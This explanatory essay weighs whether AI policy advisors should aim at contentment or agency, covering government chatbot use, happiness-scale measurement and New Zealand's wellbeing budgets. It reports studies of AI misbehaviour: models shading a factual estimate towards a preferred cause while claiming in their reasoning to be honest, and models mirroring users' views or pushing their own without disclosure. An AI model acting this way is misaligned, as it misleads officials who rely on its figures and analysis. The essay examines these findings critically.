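# Should AI Advisors to Governments Aim at Citizens' Contentment or Citizens' Agency?

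## What is an AI advisor to government, and what does it aim at?

An AI advisor to government is an AI system whose analysis or recommendations inform a public decision that an official or minister formally takes. Most are now large language models, which learn the patterns of language from huge amounts of text and can summarise evidence, compare policies or draft briefings. Each system has an objective, which is whatever its developers and users train, instruct or score it to bring about. The objective may be a formula or a few lines of prose, and calling it an objective does not imply that the system has intentions. It could be citizens' contentment or their agency, and the two conflict on some policies.

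In supporting disabled adults, for example, a government could let software work out from existing records what each person needs and send the help automatically, with no forms to fill in and no appeal. Or it could give each person a budget, let them choose their own carers and services, and let them dispute the amount. The budget takes more effort than the automatic version but gives people more control. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities* describes a randomised trial in England in which Glendinning and colleagues (2008) followed 959 people for six months, 510 with an individual budget of this kind and 449 without. *Individualized funding interventions to improve health and social care outcomes* reports that, among those who answered a standard questionnaire on psychological distress, 36% of the budget holders and 33% of the others had scores that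 suggest distress. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

An advisor with instructions to minimise distress would find nothing to choose between the two arms of that trial, and would probably go on to compare costs. An advisor with instructions to widen people's choices would back the budget before seeing any result, since choice is what the budget consists of. (The trial is only a cousin of the choice described above. A distress questionnaire is a crude stand-in for contentment, and the comparison group had ordinary services, which is not the same as an automatic system without appeal.)

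Contentment is how happy or satisfied people say they are. Wellbeing is the wider idea of how well a person's life goes for them. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories name goods, such as health, knowledge or friendship, that benefit a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. The capability approach is closely related to the list view and assesses lives by what people are actually able to do and be. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) uses this approach to simulate homelessness policy, drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities and treating homelessness as a severe loss of them.

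Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims, choose among real options and contest other people's decisions. Anyone who accepts Nussbaum's list of capabilities will count agency as part of wellbeing, because the list includes control over one's environment. A hedonist will value agency only for the pleasure it brings. The dispute over what an AI advisor should aim at is therefore between agency and one popular measure of wellbeing, what people report, rather than wellbeing as a whole. That measure may or may not reflect people's agency.

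### How far AI advice has gone

The best record of what officials ask chatbots is their own chat logs, which public records laws in the United States can force governments to release. *GovChat*, the first empirical study of its kind, used records requests to collect 3,216 chat threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota, covering 2023 to 2026. It also catalogued chatbot deployments in 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments. Much of the use was office work such as drafting emails, but 651 threads (20.2%) were policy analysis and another 508 concerned contracting. The chatbots got 19% of their legal citations wrong. They also misstated the law, and in some cases officials left a judgement about values to the chatbot.

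Fifteen jurisdictions in five states are not a representative sample of American government, and a chat thread shows what an official asked but not what the official then did. To learn that, one has to compare the log with the finished document. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes thousands of pages of logs that two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, obtained from city officials in Washington state. About half of the sentences in a mayor's final letter about a grant for the Lummi Nation fully or partly matched the chatbot's output. Officials had also asked for policy documents, talking points, speeches and replies to constituents.

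The evidence on more senior officials comes from a survey of 2,060 people that the research firm Penta Group conducted between 3 February and 20 April 2026. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* describes them as federal policymakers and senior staff, but Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds that the sample included "key opinion formers", so not all respondents hold public posts. 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts it level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used it at least daily. The most common uses were background research on policies (42%), writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40%) and brainstorming (34%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it every day (69% against 57%). People are poor judges of what shaped their opinions, so the 27% could just as easily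 be too low as too high, but this is less likely to explain the rise within a year.

British departments have tried tools built for this purpose. Policy Atlas, from the innovation foundation Nesta, searches research and policy documents from around the world and condenses them into policy options, rating the evidence behind each. Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026) report that 50 officials have tried it on live policy questions, 40 in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office. Users liked that it helped them get oriented quickly and see what other countries had done. One research officer at the health department said it saved a lot of time in finding evidence but none in understanding and weighing it. These were small pilots reported by the tool's own makers, but the officer's remark is more credible because it acknowledges a limitation.

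### Advice and automated execution

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, at least in its plans, which cover two quite different things. One is advice in the ordinary sense. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* reports that the prime minister named a National Artificial Intelligence System as an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Its role is to analyse decisions in real time and offer technical advice, while ministers still make the decisions.

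The other is execution. In April 2026 the government set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, along with training for 80,000 employees (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). By August the project also had a strategic track covering strategy, foresight and policies (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, and two days later *UAE's next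 AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported the first 17 technology partners.

The distinction matters because an official can reject a system's advice, whereas a system that executes decisions applies its objective to citizens directly. The official's role gives citizens some protection, but less than it appears to. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four parts of government before and after talking to a politically slanted model. Their allocations moved towards the model's slant, even when it ran against their own politics. An official who signs what the advisor drafted has formally made the decision, but may have contributed little else to it.

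### Where an aim gets in

An AI advisor can acquire an aim at four points: when the developer trains the model, when the developer writes rules for its conduct, when an official types a request, and when someone picks the metric for comparing options.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) lists three stages of training: pre-training on text mostly from the internet, fine-tuning on smaller sets of material for particular tasks, and alignment, in which developers adjust the model towards human preferences and safety requirements. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly trained models favour their own side of a question and how strongly they favour the user's. They first forced six models to pick a side on 220 questions without a correct answer, 50 of them on public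 policy. Then, in fresh conversations, they had a user lean towards one side and then the other, and scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. The average of the two scores measures how strongly the model favours its own side, and half the difference between them measures how strongly it favours the user's. A model that argues for whatever the user already thinks scores +4 and −4, which gives 0 for its own side and 4 for the user's.

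On the policy questions, three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B) stayed near that pattern. Grok 4.6 argued for its own side, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. So an official who leans towards the individual budget could get a better-worded version of their own opinion, the model's opinion, or no conclusion, depending on which product the department bought. Because all six models could argue either side at full strength when asked, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training, which is a fair inference, though one made by elimination. They used one English wording per type of request, and other wordings might change the numbers. The lack of disclosure is more worrying for a ministry. Across all the topics, 85% of the replies that argued against the user's stated position did not mention that the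 model had a view of its own.

Values from training can also bias estimates that look factual. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that benefited the good cause. Claude models often revised their figure until it fell on that side, while repeating in their reasoning that the estimate was honest. The task is artificial, and many of the biases the researchers found are small. But policy advice relies on many numbers that are hard to check, such as how many people will take up a benefit or how many will appeal.

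A developer can also shape an advisor's aims more openly, through written rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, covers how the model should pursue moral values and how it should relate to Anthropic. A ministry that buys access to a model also takes on its developer's rules, whether or not anyone there has read them.

The official's request also affects what an advisor aims at. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the same models in two roles that political theory has long distinguished: the delegate, who does what the people represented say they want, and the trustee, who does what will serve them in the long run. When a sentence of instruction changed the role, all four models' scores on a statement in favour of universal healthcare moved by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

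The metric is the least noticeable of the four because it looks like part of the method. An official might ask for options ranked by cost, healthy years gained or reported satisfaction, and each ranking sets a different objective. Even rating the evidence can do this. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how the Policy Atlas team gives each document a base score by category, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, and takes points off causal studies with small samples. The team acknowledges that the hierarchy "reflects a particular evidence-based worldview", and it keeps low-ranking documents in view so that users can judge for themselves. It gives adult social care as a field where interviews about people's experience may be worth more than the hierarchy allows. Trials tend to measure things like distress and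 cost. An interview study with twenty people is more likely to record how it feels to have no say over who comes into your home to help you wash. An advisor that ranks care policies by strength of evidence will therefore tend to favour whatever trials have measured, even though nobody told it to give less weight to people's control over their care.

According to Gokulan, the Emirati strategy aims to cut the time it takes to complete government operations and develop strategies by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. Appeals are slow, so they could conflict with the target for speed.

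### Ranking without a stated aim

An official probably can't avoid these questions by giving the advisor no aim and asking for a neutral summary. Fourie and colleagues divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting, and assume that none of these is neutral. *Transforming rapid evidence assessments with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a prototype app at Britain's trade department that searches research databases, suggests themes and recommends which papers deserve a closer look. The papers it passes over are unlikely to reach the minister, so the assumption is reasonable even for collecting information.

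Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán in effect tested an advisor with no stated aim. They told four models only "You are a public policy expert", described the main social problems of Spain or Germany, and asked them to divide the national social budget across twelve areas and 72 lines of spending. Each model did this six times for each country. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% in Spain and 14% in Germany, compared with 40% to 45% in real European budgets. Housing got over 8%, about four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which housing gets more attention than pensions.

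Part of the gap has a duller cause. The list that the models had to fill contained seven lines for housing and five for pensions, so a perfectly even split would give housing about 10% and pensions about 7%. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain. The real-world shares, meanwhile, nearly use up the budget before education, justice or the environment get anything, and the models had to fund all three. None of this rescues the idea of a neutral advisor, because it means that whoever drew up the list had a hand in the ranking. And the list cannot account for the differences between models that received the same one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave Spanish pensions 25.6%, and its six answers all fell between 24% and 26%. That is a steady priority which no official had asked for. (All four were older models by the time of the experiment in April 2026, and current ones may divide the money differently.)

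Something similar happens when models rank people. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank households for homelessness services and found that their rankings had almost no correlation with the official scoring systems, and in some cases a negative one. The models also gave inconsistent judgements when they lacked explicit information about risk.

Human advisers also select and slant information. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of Romanian legislation, points out that politicians have always relied on staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks to filter and frame what reaches them. It treats the politician as a principal who delegates work to an agent and cannot see everything the agent does. When the agent is an AI, biases from training take the place of a human agent's private interests. But a minister usually knows which party a human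 analyst belongs to and can allow for it. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* warns that an official who doesn't question a model's first draft may miss that it has "implicitly elevated some political principles over others", and so send the minister a recommendation that conflicts with the minister's own views.

An AI advisor's aim is often stated in a single word that is left undefined. In *Using AI to generate policy blueprints*, Nesta promises that Policy Atlas will pinpoint the ideas that "could have the greatest impact", but doesn't say what the impact is on. Suppose an official asks an advisor to compare automatic support for disabled adults with a budget the adults control themselves, and doesn't say what the support is for. The advisor has to decide how to treat the right to dispute the amount. It can list that right as a benefit,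 count it under administrative costs, or leave it out because no trial has measured it. Whichever it does, the official will probably read the result as a summary of the evidence.

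## How reliable are happiness scores as a guide to policy?

An official could give an AI advisor a goal for support for disabled adults by naming a score that the support should raise. The best-developed score of this kind is life satisfaction, which statisticians measure by asking people to rate it. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) collects the ratings, and HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how civil servants can convert them into pounds and weigh them against a policy's cost.

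The ONS asks four questions. One is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The others are about how worthwhile people feel the things they do are, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. People answer each on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A higher score is better on every question except the one about anxiety.

Answers to the four wellbeing questions can point in different directions. Someone who gives up work to nurse a dying parent may find those months deeply worthwhile and still feel anxious and unhappy on most days. Life satisfaction is an overall judgement, in which people weigh their feelings along with their hopes and what others have achieved. HM Treasury uses it for valuation because many studies already do, and because there is no standard way to put a price on the other three measures. This choice affects which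 policies look good, because a lasting change such as losing a job clearly affects life satisfaction, while a trip to the cinema hardly changes it, even if it made for a happy evening.

None of the four questions is about what makes people satisfied. Analysts infer that by comparing the scores of people in different circumstances, which is sensible because people are often wrong about what will make them happy. But the scores also depend on how the survey is run. Telephone and face-to-face answers differ enough that HM Treasury advises against comparing them, and an earlier question on another topic can affect the answer. The main survey samples more than 300,000 adults a year but leaves out people in care homes and prisons, who have less say than most over how they spend their days.

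### Turning answers into money

Analysts should consider several other methods of valuing an effect before they use life satisfaction. If the government already has an agreed method, as it does for health, crime and air pollution, they should use that. Otherwise they look for a market price, and then for choices that reveal what people would give up to get the benefit. If neither exists, or if people tend to misjudge what the benefit will do for them, analysts can use life satisfaction, provided that a survey or evaluation shows what the policy caused. Without that evidence, they describe the effect in words.

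Good evidence of causation usually comes from a randomised trial or a natural experiment, in which an event outside people's control changes their circumstances. Comparing people who joined a programme with people who didn't may only show that happier people join programmes. HM Treasury has almost no confidence in very small trials of trivial interventions.

Analysts multiply the effect in points by the number of people affected and the number of years it lasts. The result is in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. Each is worth £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. For fairness, the value is the same for rich and poor people.

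Suppose a programme for 2,000 disabled adults raises their life satisfaction by 0.3 points on average for two years:

0.3 × 2,000 × 2 = 1,200 WELLBYs

1,200 × £13,000 = £15.6 million

The benefit is £12 million with the low value and £19.2 million with the high value. A full appraisal would also discount later years, at 1.5% a year for the first three decades. If the first year counts in full, discounting reduces the total to about £15.5 million.

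The price year matters more. To update the £13,000, analysts multiply it by the ratio of current to 2019 prices, and by the same ratio for real income per head raised to the power of 1.3. The exponent reflects the assumption that an extra pound adds less satisfaction as people get richer, so it takes more pounds to buy the same gain. If prices had risen by 25% since 2019 and real income per head by 2%, a WELLBY would be worth about £16,700 and the programme about £20 million. An advisor that compared the 2019 figure with this year's costs would undervalue every such programme.

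The two ends of the range from £10,000 to £16,000 come from different methods, so the range is not a margin of error. The lower figure starts from the value that the government already puts on a year of life in full health, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and HM Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead. A healthy year is therefore worth seven points, and dividing £70,158 by 7 gives £10,023 per point. The choice of 1 is largely a judgement. A small British study put the level at about 2, which would give £11,693.

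The higher figure comes from the link between income and satisfaction. In a 2021 study by Daniel Fujiwara, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income (which means multiplying income by about 2.7) raised life satisfaction by 1.25 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The guidance converts this to 1.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10 by multiplying by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. It then divides average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 to get £15,649. The guidance could instead have matched the ends of the two scales by multiplying by 10/6, which would give about £14,700. The official £13,000 is the midpoint of the rounded lower and higher figures, which is a reasonable compromise but not a measured value.

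Other methods can give quite different values for the same event. When Anglian Water, a water company, commissioned research on sewage flooding inside homes, the WELLBY method put the harm at £145,220 per property. A survey that asked customers about reducing the risk of a flood gave £101,500. HM Treasury notes that the first figure comes from actual floods and the second from a hypothetical risk, which may explain part of the gap. It also suggests there is a case for lowering the satisfaction-based values. Something other than the floods may also have lowered the satisfaction scores.

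A less visible problem is that some benefits hardly affect the scores. The guidance warns that wellbeing measures do not capture well the value of having an option that one may never use, or of small changes in risk, such as a slightly safer road. A disabled person's right to dispute the size of their care budget involves both. Most people will never use it, and it slightly lowers each person's chance of being stuck with a bad decision. An advisor that counted only WELLBYs could easily value this right at zero while counting its full administrative cost. The guidance doesn't require this, since analysts are supposed to describe important effects that they cannot price. But an advisor with a single score as its objective cannot take those descriptions into account.

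### Does the scale give more than an order?

This arithmetic assumes that going from 3 to 4 on the scale is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. HM Treasury openly states this assumption, which treats the scores as what economists call cardinal, like degrees on a thermometer. If the scores are only ordinal, like places in a race, a 7 is better than a 6 but nobody can say by how much, and averages mean little.

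The ranking of two groups by average happiness can depend on how the answers are numbered. If everyone in group X answers 5, while half of group Y answers 2 and half answers 7, X has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring all the scores keeps them in the same order, but X's average is now 25 and Y's is 26.5, because squaring makes the steps near the top of the scale larger than those near the bottom. If the answers give only an order, the squared scores are as legitimate as the original ones, and the data cannot show which group is happier.

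The economists Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, applied this objection to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, comparisons between countries, and the Easterlin paradox, which is that rising national income does not seem to make people happier over time. None of the nine holds without some assumption about how happiness is distributed.

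The usual assumption is that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang then stretched the upper end of the scale by an exponential transformation, whose strength they call c. After stretching, a group's average depends on its spread as well as its original average:

new average = exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

where μ is the group's original average and σ² is its variance, a measure of spread. Two groups draw level when c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²). If the first group has an average of 0.6 and a variance of 1.0, and the second has 0.5 and 1.2, they are level at c = 1, and any stronger stretch puts the second group ahead. If the happier group also has the wider spread, stretching the lower end reverses the order instead. So unless the spreads are exactly equal, some transformation of this kind will reverse the ranking. In the journal version, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019),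 they describe the transformations that overturn the nine findings as "plausible".

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that renumbering the answers can reverse a result only if one group has a larger share of people at or above some score and the other group has a larger share at or above a different score. In the small case, everyone in X scores at least 3 but only half of Y does, while half of Y scores at least 6 and nobody in X does. Renumbering can therefore favour either group. If Y's higher-scoring half had answered 5 instead of 7, Y would not have the larger share at or above any score, and no renumbering that kept the answers in order could make Y the happier group.

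They then re-examined the Easterlin paradox for the United States, using answers from 1973 to 2006. As income per head grew, the shares of Americans who called themselves "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell, while the share who said "pretty happy" rose. With the answers numbered 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. To cancel the fall, the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" would have to be 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which isn't absurd. But even if the upper step were worth nothing, the rise in happiness would not be statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

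Bond and Lang found significant reversals because their method lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative, since no data show how happiness varies among such people. In long-running German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables, such as employment and marriage. *The comparability of subjective scales*, a report on the website of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, also argues that there is good reason to reject the assumptions Bond and Lang depend on.

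The philosopher Michael Plant offers a more general reply in *A Happy Probability* (2024). He thinks the useful question is how close the scores are to cardinal, since they may be slightly off without it making any practical difference. This seems right, and it turns a dispute about principle into one that experiments can help settle.

### How people use the scale

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ran the experiments. They first needed a measure of how uneven a scale is. On a scale from 0 to 10 there are ten steps between neighbouring answers. Their measure, C, compares the variance of the sizes of those steps with the largest variance possible:

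C = √(variance of the steps / largest possible variance)

C is 0 if all ten steps are equal, and 1 if a single step accounts for the whole difference between the best and worst lives.

They then estimated C in four ways, with 1,268 adults in the United Kingdom recruited online. In the first, half the participants answered the ordinary life satisfaction question, while the other half were also told to treat all the steps as equal. A difference between the two sets of answers would suggest that people don't normally do so. In the second and third, participants rated how tall and how heavy they were from 0 to 10, and later gave their actual measurements, which showed how many centimetres or kilograms each step stood for. In the fourth, participants took a test of whether they understood the task, then moved sliders to show how far apart they felt the answers were. Among those who passed, 42%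 said their steps were equal.

The four estimates of C were 0.105 for the instruction, 0.111 for height, 0.151 for weight and 0.105 for the sliders, so people's steps are only mildly uneven. Researchers know roughly how uneven the steps are but not which ones are larger, because the methods gave conflicting results. Using height as a guide also assumes that people rate their lives in the way they rate their height. Still, the methods have different weaknesses, so it is unlikely that all of them understated the problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat any scale with C up to 0.15 as plausible and anything above 0.30 as implausible.

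By this measure, squaring the scores in the small case has a C of about 0.19, slightly more than people's actual use of the scale seems to justify. But the two groups come out equal at a C of only about 0.05, where each step on the scale is worth about 0.8 between 2 and 5 and about 1.2 between 5 and 7. A minister choosing between X and Y based on those answers would have no firm reason to prefer either.

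Published findings hold up better. Kaiser and Lepinteur searched 30 leading economics journals for studies of life satisfaction and similar measures from 2010 to May 2025, and reproduced 72 papers. These contain 28,513 coefficients, each an estimate of how wellbeing changes with a factor such as income, age or a policy, and the papers' conclusions rested on 3,163 of them. For each coefficient, the researchers looked for the least uneven spacing between scores that would reverse its sign, so that something that seemed to make people happier would seem to make them less happy.

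If any scale that keeps the order of people's answers is allowed, about 60% of the coefficients can change sign. Within the plausible range of scales, the share is 18%. Most of the 28,513 coefficients are for control variables that the papers never printed, and the share that can change sign is lower among the coefficients of interest. Plausible scales reversed almost none of the coefficients of interest that were significant at the 5% level. Results from natural experiments and randomised trials were also harder to reverse.

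Bond and Lang were right that many results are reversible in principle, but as their critics pointed out, this rarely threatens a well-supported finding. An official can be fairly confident that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and that higher income raises it. Results that are barely significant at the 5% level deserve more caution, because a mildly uneven scale is often enough to make them insignificant.

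Replacing satisfaction with another survey measure would not solve the problem. When Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the exercise on papers from five top economics journals, they could reverse 41% of results on wellbeing, 58% on trust and 77% on attitudes to risk with some order-preserving scale. A government that measured agency by asking people to rate their control over their lives from 0 to 10 would face the same doubt about whether the steps on the scale were equal.

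### From signs to trade-offs

To decide whether a problem deserves attention, a government only needs to know the direction of its effect on happiness. To divide a budget, it also needs to know how much one improvement is worth relative to another, and the evidence on this is much weaker.

Nine of the reproduced papers estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. Kaiser and Lepinteur divided the first effect by the second to see how much income would make up for being out of work. Averaged across the papers, the ratio could be anywhere from 0 to −10 on plausible scales. Studies that compare different people at one time gave steadier results, averaging −2.37 if the steps on the happiness scale are equal and between −1.32 and −3.29 on plausible scales. Studies that follow the same people over time usually give better evidence of cause, but here their results were less stable,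 ranging from −3.23 to −9.14.

Suppose a government must choose between a programme that finds jobs for unemployed people and one that raises household incomes by 10%. At a ratio of −2.37, one job adds as much satisfaction, beyond the effect of the wage, as a 10% rise for about 25 people. At −1.32 the figure is 14 people, and at −3.29 it is 35. If finding one person a job costs as much as a 10% rise for 20 people, the advisor recommends the jobs programme when it assumes equal steps on the satisfaction scale. With a slightly different scale that fits the experiments just as well, it recommends the cash, even though every estimate keeps its sign.

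An optimiser, meaning any person or software that looks for the highest-scoring option, makes this worse. If each programme's yield in WELLBYs per pound stays the same however much is spent on it, the highest total comes from putting all the money into the programme with the highest yield. A small change in the ratio can therefore move the entire budget from one programme to another. A human official with the same figures would probably fund some of each, which limits the damage if the ratio is wrong.

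Comparing many options adds a further bias. Errors in the assumed steps will make some options look better than they are, and those options are the most likely to rank first. This happens even with an honest advisor and honest data, and even if the AI hasn't learned to raise the score without improving lives.

The same instability affects the price of a WELLBY, since its upper value of £16,000 comes from the estimated effect of income. HM Treasury acknowledges that valuations are very sensitive to that effect. If a different scale halved the effect, the upper value would rise to about £31,000.

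Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that analysts routinely test their results on other scales. An AI advisor could do this with little computation by ranking the options again under thousands of mildly uneven scales and telling the official how often each option came first. If the jobs programme came first on nearly all of them, the official would have a good reason to choose it. If it came first on 55%, the satisfaction data would offer little guidance, and the official would have to decide on other grounds.

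### Comparing people, and the same person over time

So far the argument has assumed that everyone uses the scale in the same way. But even if the steps on the scale are equal for each person, one person might give a 6 to a life that another would call an 8. *A Happy Probability* gives the example of the *World Happiness Report*, an annual ranking that put Finland first in 2023 with an average of 7.8. The ranking makes sense only if a given score means the same to a Finn as to an American.

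Bond and Lang tested whether different groups use the answers to happiness questions in the same way. If a question has three possible answers, the responses can't show whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With a fourth answer, they could fix two of the boundaries between answers at the same place for every group and check whether the third also fell in the same place. It did not in any of the data they could test. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so these failures could mean that the curve is wrong rather than that groups report differently.

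People use happiness scales differently, and how much this matters depends on the comparison. A large randomised trial splits people with high and low standards about evenly between its arms, so a general tendency to answer high or low cancels out. Differences in how widely people spread their answers don't cancel as well. Someone who only answers between 4 and 6 will show a small change even when their life improves a lot, so a programme that serves many such people will look less effective than others. The risk is greatest when a government uses the raw scores to decide who needs help. If disabled people in one region are more willing than those in another to call a hard life a 7, an advisor that sends money to low scorers will pass them over.

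One problem with interpreting changes in happiness scores over time is adaptation, in which people get used to new circumstances and their feelings return part of the way to where they were. HM Treasury cites evidence of this for promotions, divorce, regular medical treatment and extra income beyond basic needs. But people's satisfaction stays low for as long as they are unemployed, noise and unpleasant working conditions go on bothering them, and the benefits of volunteering last. People seem to adapt least to whatever keeps drawing their attention.

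Adaptation is a real change in how people feel, so it belongs in the calculation. If the programme for 2,000 disabled adults raised satisfaction by 0.3 points in the first year but only 0.1 in the second, it would produce 800 WELLBYs instead of 1,200, worth £10.4 million instead of £15.6 million. An evaluation that stopped after six months would miss the difference. (Whether a government should accept people's satisfaction with poor circumstances that they have got used to is a moral question, and better measurement cannot answer it.)

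The other problem is that people may change what they mean by the numbers. A woman might rate her life 7 before an accident leaves her unable to walk, and 7 again three years later. She may be as satisfied as before. Or she may feel worse but now judge her life against what seems possible for her, so that she gives a 7 to a life she would once have called a 5. Mark Fabian calls this shift scale norming, and argued in 2022 that it undermines the use of life satisfaction data to judge welfare. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite Fabian's paper but deliberately set the problem aside, so their fairly reassuring results on signs do not cover it.

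The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If her feelings have recovered, money for adapting her home may add little to her satisfaction, whatever else it lets her do. If her standards have dropped, the loss remains and the money could help a great deal. Her score is 7 in both cases, so an advisor with only her scores would make the same recommendation. Interviewers could ask her to compare her life now with her life before the accident. Memory is a poor guide to past feelings, but her answer would give the advisor some evidence that the two scores leave out.

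## What happened when governments budgeted for wellbeing?

Some governments have tried to guide spending with a broad list of things that make lives go well, instead of one score. New Zealand added a duty to do this to its budget law in 2020 and repealed the duty six years later. Bhutan, Wales and the United Kingdom have each tried a different design.

### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand's list is the Living Standards Framework. The campaign group WEAll Aotearoa, in its *Public Finance Act Submission*, traces it to 2010, when the centre-right National Party led the government. The version used for the 2019 budget had twelve domains that described how people were living at the time, including health, housing, income, safety and social connections. It also had four stocks of capital (natural, human, social, and financial and physical) that represented what future generations would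 inherit. Contentment was one of the domains, called subjective wellbeing. Another, civic engagement and governance, was the closest the framework came to agency. The framework had no weights, so officials couldn't use it to work out how much of one domain was worth giving up for another.

In May 2019 Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government published what it called the Wellbeing Budget. Officials used the framework's indicators to find areas where New Zealanders were doing badly, and ministers chose five priorities, including mental health and child wellbeing. A department that wanted money had to state which domains its proposal would affect, for whom and on what evidence. Ministers then compared the bids against the priorities. Mental health got about NZ$1.9 billion over several years.

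Total spending is a poor measure of how much the method mattered. *Beyond the Bottom Line*, an opinion piece by Gail Duncan in Waatea News, puts the money for wellbeing activities at about NZ$26 billion over four years. That is roughly all the new spending in the budget, including money for schools and hospitals that most governments would have spent anyway. A department could also describe an existing proposal in the framework's terms without changing it.

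### A duty to explain

New Zealand's Parliament made the approach a legal duty in June 2020. Under the *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020*, before each budget the finance minister had to announce the wellbeing objectives that would guide it and explain how they would support long-term wellbeing. A second document, published with the budget, had to explain how the objectives had guided the decisions. The Treasury also had to report on the state of wellbeing at least every four years, with indicators it selected using "its best professional judgements".

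The objectives had to cover social, economic, environmental and cultural wellbeing, along with anything else ministers believed would help New Zealanders in the long run. The Act contained no targets or penalties, and a government could comply by writing an explanation.

Finance minister Grant Robertson said the law put New Zealand in a world-leading position, according to Scoop's *Govts To Consider Wider Measures Of Success As Wellbeing Amendment Bill Passes*. National and its ally ACT voted against it and called it gesture politics, The Hugo Group reported. Most respondents to the government's 2018 public consultation had supported the duty, but many had warned that it would need support from both sides of politics to last, and the division between the parties did matter later.

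The Treasury published its first wellbeing report, *Te Tai Waiora*, in November 2022. According to WEAll Aotearoa's summary, *New Zealand's first national wellbeing report*, incomes and health were improving, and life satisfaction and trust were high compared with other rich countries. Housing, education and mental health were worse, especially for young people. A government that looked only at average life satisfaction might have missed these problems.

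John Ryan, the Auditor-General, reviewed the report in August 2023. In the *Auditor-General's overview*, he accepted that it met the legal requirements but saw less evidence that it had started a wider debate. In *Part 4* of the same commentary, his office found much of the report hard for non-experts to follow, with unexplained terms such as "shadow prices". The Treasury had consulted the public earlier about the framework, but it tested the report's indicators only with public bodies, academics and other experts. It told the auditors that consulting widely on the report would conflict with its ability to give its own expert and objective opinion. The auditors replied that what matters to people is central to any account of a nation's wellbeing. The Treasury had a point about measurement, since a public meeting can't establish whether a housing statistic is accurate. But expertise doesn't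 settle which aspects of wellbeing to include, or how much each should count.

The report did affect one budget. In 2023 ministers made what they called slight revisions to their objectives, with more emphasis on young people's literacy, numeracy and mental health. They also said the Treasury's findings were broadly consistent with their existing objectives. The Office of the Auditor-General called this a good start, but cited a finding by the Productivity Commission, a government research body, that New Zealand's approach focused heavily on measurement and had little connection to how the public service was run.

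### The repeal

National returned to power in late 2023, and the duty still applied to its first budget. The New Zealand Government's *Annex 4*, part of the 2024 budget documents, lists three goals: a stronger economy that lifts real incomes, more efficient and responsive public services, and a return to disciplined public spending. It then says, "These goals are also the Government's wellbeing objectives." It cites extra money for justice, health and education, and savings elsewhere, as evidence that the objectives had guided the budget.

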